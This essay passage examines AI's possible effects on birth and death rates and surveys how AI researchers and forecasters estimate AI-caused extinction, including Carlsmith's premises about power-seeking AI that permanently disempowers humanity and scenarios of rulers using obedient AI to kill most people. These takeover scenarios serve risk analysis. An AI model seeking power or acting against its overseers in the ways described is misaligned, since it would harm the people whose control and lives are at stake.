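AI could also remove some of the reasons people decide against having children, such as a lack of money. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues studied winners of Swedish lotteries, which distribute wealth almost at random. Men who won more money were more likely to marry and had more children, but they found no clear effect on women's fertility. If an automated economy paid everyone a generous income, some people might have larger families. But birth rates have generally fallen as countries became richer, so lottery wins may be a poor guide to what happens when everyone's income rises together.

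More free time might also raise birth rates. In 2021, while many Americans were working from home, mothers born in the United States had about 71,000 more babies than expected from earlier trends, according to Bailey, Currie and Schwandt. Government payments and other changes during the pandemic could also explain the increase, which was small compared with the country's more than three million births a year.

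Better reproductive medicine could help people who want children but cannot have them, or who start trying too late. A commenter on Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* (2025) suggests that artificial wombs could overturn the projections. Such technology would do less where people want small families. Gietel-Basten and colleagues describe sizeable populations where most people consider about one child ideal.

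The largest change would come from ending death by disease and old age. The Globe Post considers the possibility that death rates fall to zero, which would let the population grow despite low fertility. With 1.3 children per woman and nobody dying, each generation would add 62% as many people as the one before. The total would never shrink, and would rise towards about 2.6 times the size of the first generation. AI-driven medicine could therefore prevent a collapse even if fertility stayed low, but nobody has shown that such medicine is possible.

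### Why this route is slow and reversible

At 1.3 children per woman, the population halves about every 43 years once the decline is fully under way. From 100 million, it would take another 600 years or so to fall to 5,000, a threshold that forecasters have used for extinction. New Scientist's *Feedback* (2025) reports a much earlier extinction date, 2339, from the demographers David Swanson and Jeff Tayman. They extrapolated the drop in fertility between 2019 and 2024, so their forecast depends on the rate continuing to fall. Those five years included a pandemic and are a weak basis for a forecast spanning three centuries.

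Astral Codex Ten's *slightly against underpopulation* calls the idea that underpopulation could cause extinction "100% false". It also predicts that the population will take centuries to fall below its present level, which now looks too confident, since this happens before 2100 in the UN's low scenario. The claim about extinction is easier to defend, because people would have many generations to change course.

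They would need only to return to about 2.1 children per woman to stop the decline, though an old population would keep shrinking for some decades. Spears, Vyas and colleagues modelled such recoveries in 2024 and found that the population's eventual size depends on when the recovery begins. At 1.3 children per woman, each 43-year delay would halve that eventual size. Even with three children per woman, 100 million people would need about 370 years to become 8.2 billion again.

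A population that is able to recover might still not do so. Geruso and Spears find that policies to encourage births can noticeably change annual birth figures but have little effect on how many children women have over their lives. Their earlier *With a Whimper* (Spears and Geruso, 2023) raised the same concern as RAND about how vulnerable a small population would be. A population of a hundred million would be far larger than a species needs to recover, but it might lose some of the specialised industries and research that help protect people today.

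A recovery would also require people to be free to have larger families. Low birth rates would be much harder to reverse if people had already lost their income and political influence to an automated economy, because they might want more children but lack the land or housing to raise them.

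## How probable experts think it is

In the latest large survey by AI Impacts, the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Some of this gap is real disagreement, but the two groups also answered different questions.

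### What AI researchers answered

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers that 2,778 of them gave in late 2023. The main extinction question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered this version, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

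Those figures are now history, because AI Impacts asked again in December 2024. The results, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. A quarter of respondents said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more, according to the commentator Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

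The 2024 survey asked about extinction only together with disempowerment, and the main version of the question set no deadline. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone and someone who thinks it might permanently rule over people who live comfortably could both answer 10%. The result therefore doesn't show how much of that 10% is the risk of deaths.

AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, and about 10% of the recipients replied. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the survey overstates how common worry is. Across all versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. If such people were three times as likely as others to reply, they would make up about 26% of those invited. Grace, who leads the survey, has addressed the narrower problem of people who start the survey and give up partway. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median in an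 earlier round would have stayed at 5% even in the worst case, but this analysis doesn't cover people who never started. There may also be a bias in the other direction. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws from.

### How the question changes the answer

In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, twice the median for the general question. The two medians are inconsistent as probabilities, because losing control is only one way AI could cause the outcome. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

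Another version of the question asked only about the next 100 years, and the median answer was again 5%. IFLScience reported both 5% figures as means, although the mean for the general question was more than three times as high. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

Answers about dates are even more sensitive to wording. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave even odds that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, which is nearly the same achievement, the date was 2098, 56 years later.

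News reports can also misstate the period an estimate covers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which had only about four years left.

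### What forecasters answered

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran its tournament on existential risks from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in the various risks. They made predictions, argued about them in teams, and revised them. These were the median answers about AI:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
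|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |

These questions are less ambiguous than the ones AI Impacts used, because they set a deadline and don't mention disempowerment. The second row is the closest thing to a forecast of mass depopulation, and both groups thought the event it describes was several times more likely than extinction.

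The two groups' estimates of the probability of extinction also differed about eightfold, even after months of discussion. The experts know more about AI, but people who think AI is dangerous may be more likely to become experts on its dangers.

The institute returned to the second outcome in late spring 2026, when it asked experts and forecasters about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Bloomberg, in an article that Insider.gr republished in Greek, calls the institute's polls the best attempt it knows of to put numbers on AI's future. Bloomberg's own view is that AI probably won't kill everyone, but the chances are still worryingly high.

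*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a larger study that uses a much lower threshold for harm. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm of another kind. A million deaths is about one in 8,200 people worldwide, and a large enough cyberattack could cause the financial losses without killing anyone. The study is evidence that experts expect serious damage soon, but it provides almost no evidence about how likely they think extinction is.

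### Multiplying premises

Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can feasibly build highly capable systems that plan and pursue goals | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still attractive to use | 40% |
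| Some of those in use seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is his original 5%. His later estimate of above 10% needn't involve a large change to the probability of any premise. Raising each of the first five by 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes about 75%, is enough to double the product.

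His estimate also concerns loss of power, so the chance of extinction is that estimate multiplied by the chance that a takeover kills everyone. Greenblatt puts that second chance at roughly 25%, which would turn a 10% chance of catastrophe into a 2.5% chance of extinction.

The result depends heavily on how confident someone is in each step. Six premises at 80% each give

0.8⁶ ≈ 26%,

and six at 50% each give

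0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%.

The estimate also depends on how finely someone divides the argument. If a critic splits each of the six premises into two and gives every part 80%, the estimate falls from 26% to 7%, even though the argument is no weaker. The critic's mistake is to give each part the same probability as the original premise, when each part must be likelier than the whole.

### Two ways to get it wrong

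The multiplication is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. People often judge each premise separately and then multiply, which treats the premises as independent. Suppose all six depend on one unknown fact, such as how hard it is to control advanced AI. If control is hard, each premise has a 90% chance of being true. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely will give each premise 50% and arrive at 1.6%. The correct answer is

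0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%,

which is 17 times as high.

Links between premises can also lower the overall estimate. If an AI did a trillion dollars of damage, governments might become much stricter about AI, making a complete takeover less likely. Carlsmith's method allows for both effects because his probabilities are conditional, but it is hard to imagine that a surprising premise is true and then revise everything else to match.

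The other mistake is to treat the chance of one route as the total risk. Carlsmith's 10% estimate covers misaligned AI seeking power before 2070. It leaves out terrorists, wars between states, and everything after that date. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying capability, autonomy and access as if a single formula applied to every route, since people can misuse a system with hardly any autonomy to do great harm.

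Adding up the routes is not easy either. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* gives the five highest figures from the study of 272 experts:

- 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities
- 21% for weapons and cyberattacks
- 18% for concentration of power
- 16.6% for an AI race
- 12.8% for false information

If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63%. But the categories overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs in both of the first two. If the smaller risks occurred only as part of the largest, the chance would be 21.5%. It would rise to 89.9% if no two ever occurred together. The researchers say that nobody should combine the figures into one, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

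### Whether such numbers are worth anything

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of AI's existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they can count past impacts and calculate orbits, but nobody has a record of past AI takeovers or a tested theory of how one would happen. They see the existing estimates as personal judgements expressed as numbers. Geoffrey Hinton comes close to agreeing. He said that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, though he also said that 10% "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

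The choice of respondents makes the estimates even less reliable. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative.

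Respondents may also be repeating one another. 10% is a recurring answer to quite different questions, whether or not they set a deadline or include disempowerment. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and their median answer was also 10%. The models agreed with one another far more closely than the researchers did, but 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so their answers are not independent of the human debate. People who have read the same surveys may not be much more independent.

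A good record on other questions would make forecasts of extinction more credible, but the forecasters' record on AI progress is weak. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, though this doesn't show that they underestimated the danger.

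Rare disasters are even harder to learn from. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and none of them happens. That result had a 37% chance if 1% was right, and a 90% chance if the true figure was 0.1%. So even a hundred questions barely distinguish a good forecaster from one who exaggerates tenfold. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes the related objection that scientific claims have to be falsifiable.

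The usual reply is that governments can't avoid having an estimate. A government that lets companies build more powerful AI is acting as if the risk is low enough to accept, even if no official writes down a figure. One of Hanania's readers adds that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction justify very similar policies, since both are far too high.

This argument has some merit. A policy that reduced the risk of extinction by a tenth would save, in expectation, about 3 million of the people now alive if the superforecasters' 0.38% is right, and about 25 million if the experts' 3% is right. Either figure would justify a great deal of safety research, but the smaller one might not justify giving up AI's benefits for decades. A critic who thinks even 0.38% could be a thousand times too high won't accept either calculation.

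Another reader of Hanania's essay points out that some forecasters may give a low number because they expect governments to regulate AI. It would then be a mistake to cite their forecasts as evidence that regulation is unnecessary.

These probability estimates don't determine which policy to adopt. AI Impacts asked the researchers in its 2024 survey which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Thirty-four percent chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. In a newer survey, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

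### Where the disagreement lies

Koçak and colleagues studied the reasoning of podcast guests and found little sign that experts disagree about existential risk because they value different things, which would keep better evidence from bringing their estimates together. They compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments and looked for the claims on which each pair first disagreed. Of these points of disagreement, 40% were claims about what causes what, 26% were forecasts, and 11% were about values. Claims about present facts made up 19%, although they were the most common kind of claim in the arguments.

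Among guests on one podcast, the most common pessimistic argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no room for people. The most common optimistic argument was that there is no credible way to build superintelligence soon. The pessimists are addressing Carlsmith's third and fourth premises while the optimists are disputing his first, so both could be right. Other optimists answer the pessimists directly, arguing that AI will lack dangerous drives because people, not evolution, design it. How often guests make an argument doesn't measure how good it is, but the count helps show which premises need evidence.

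The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion by bringing opponents together. Its *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes weeks of discussion among 22 people. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much. They also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and might change their minds, but they expected one of the best to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

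But the two groups nearly agreed when the institute asked about the next thousand years. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. This question covered more outcomes and a longer period than the earlier one, so the answers aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that many sceptics doubt that AI will do such harm soon more than they doubt that it ever could.

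### Cases without an estimate

Most of these numbers concern AI in general or the loss of control over it. None of the surveys or tournaments described here included a separate question about rulers who use obedient AI to kill most people, or about governments that let their people starve to keep up with a rival. The nearest figure is the 18% for concentration of power, but a government could cross that study's threshold by damaging democracy enough, without killing anyone. Barnett's estimates are about wages and don't cover deaths.

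The tournament also left out a collapse in births. It counted deaths within a five-year period, so a population that shrank by 99% over three centuries because people had few children would not count.

The AI Impacts question excludes populectomy almost by definition. If a few thousand people used AI to kill everyone else and then ran the world, humanity would not be extinct, and the human species would still be in power. A researcher certain that this would happen could correctly answer 0%.
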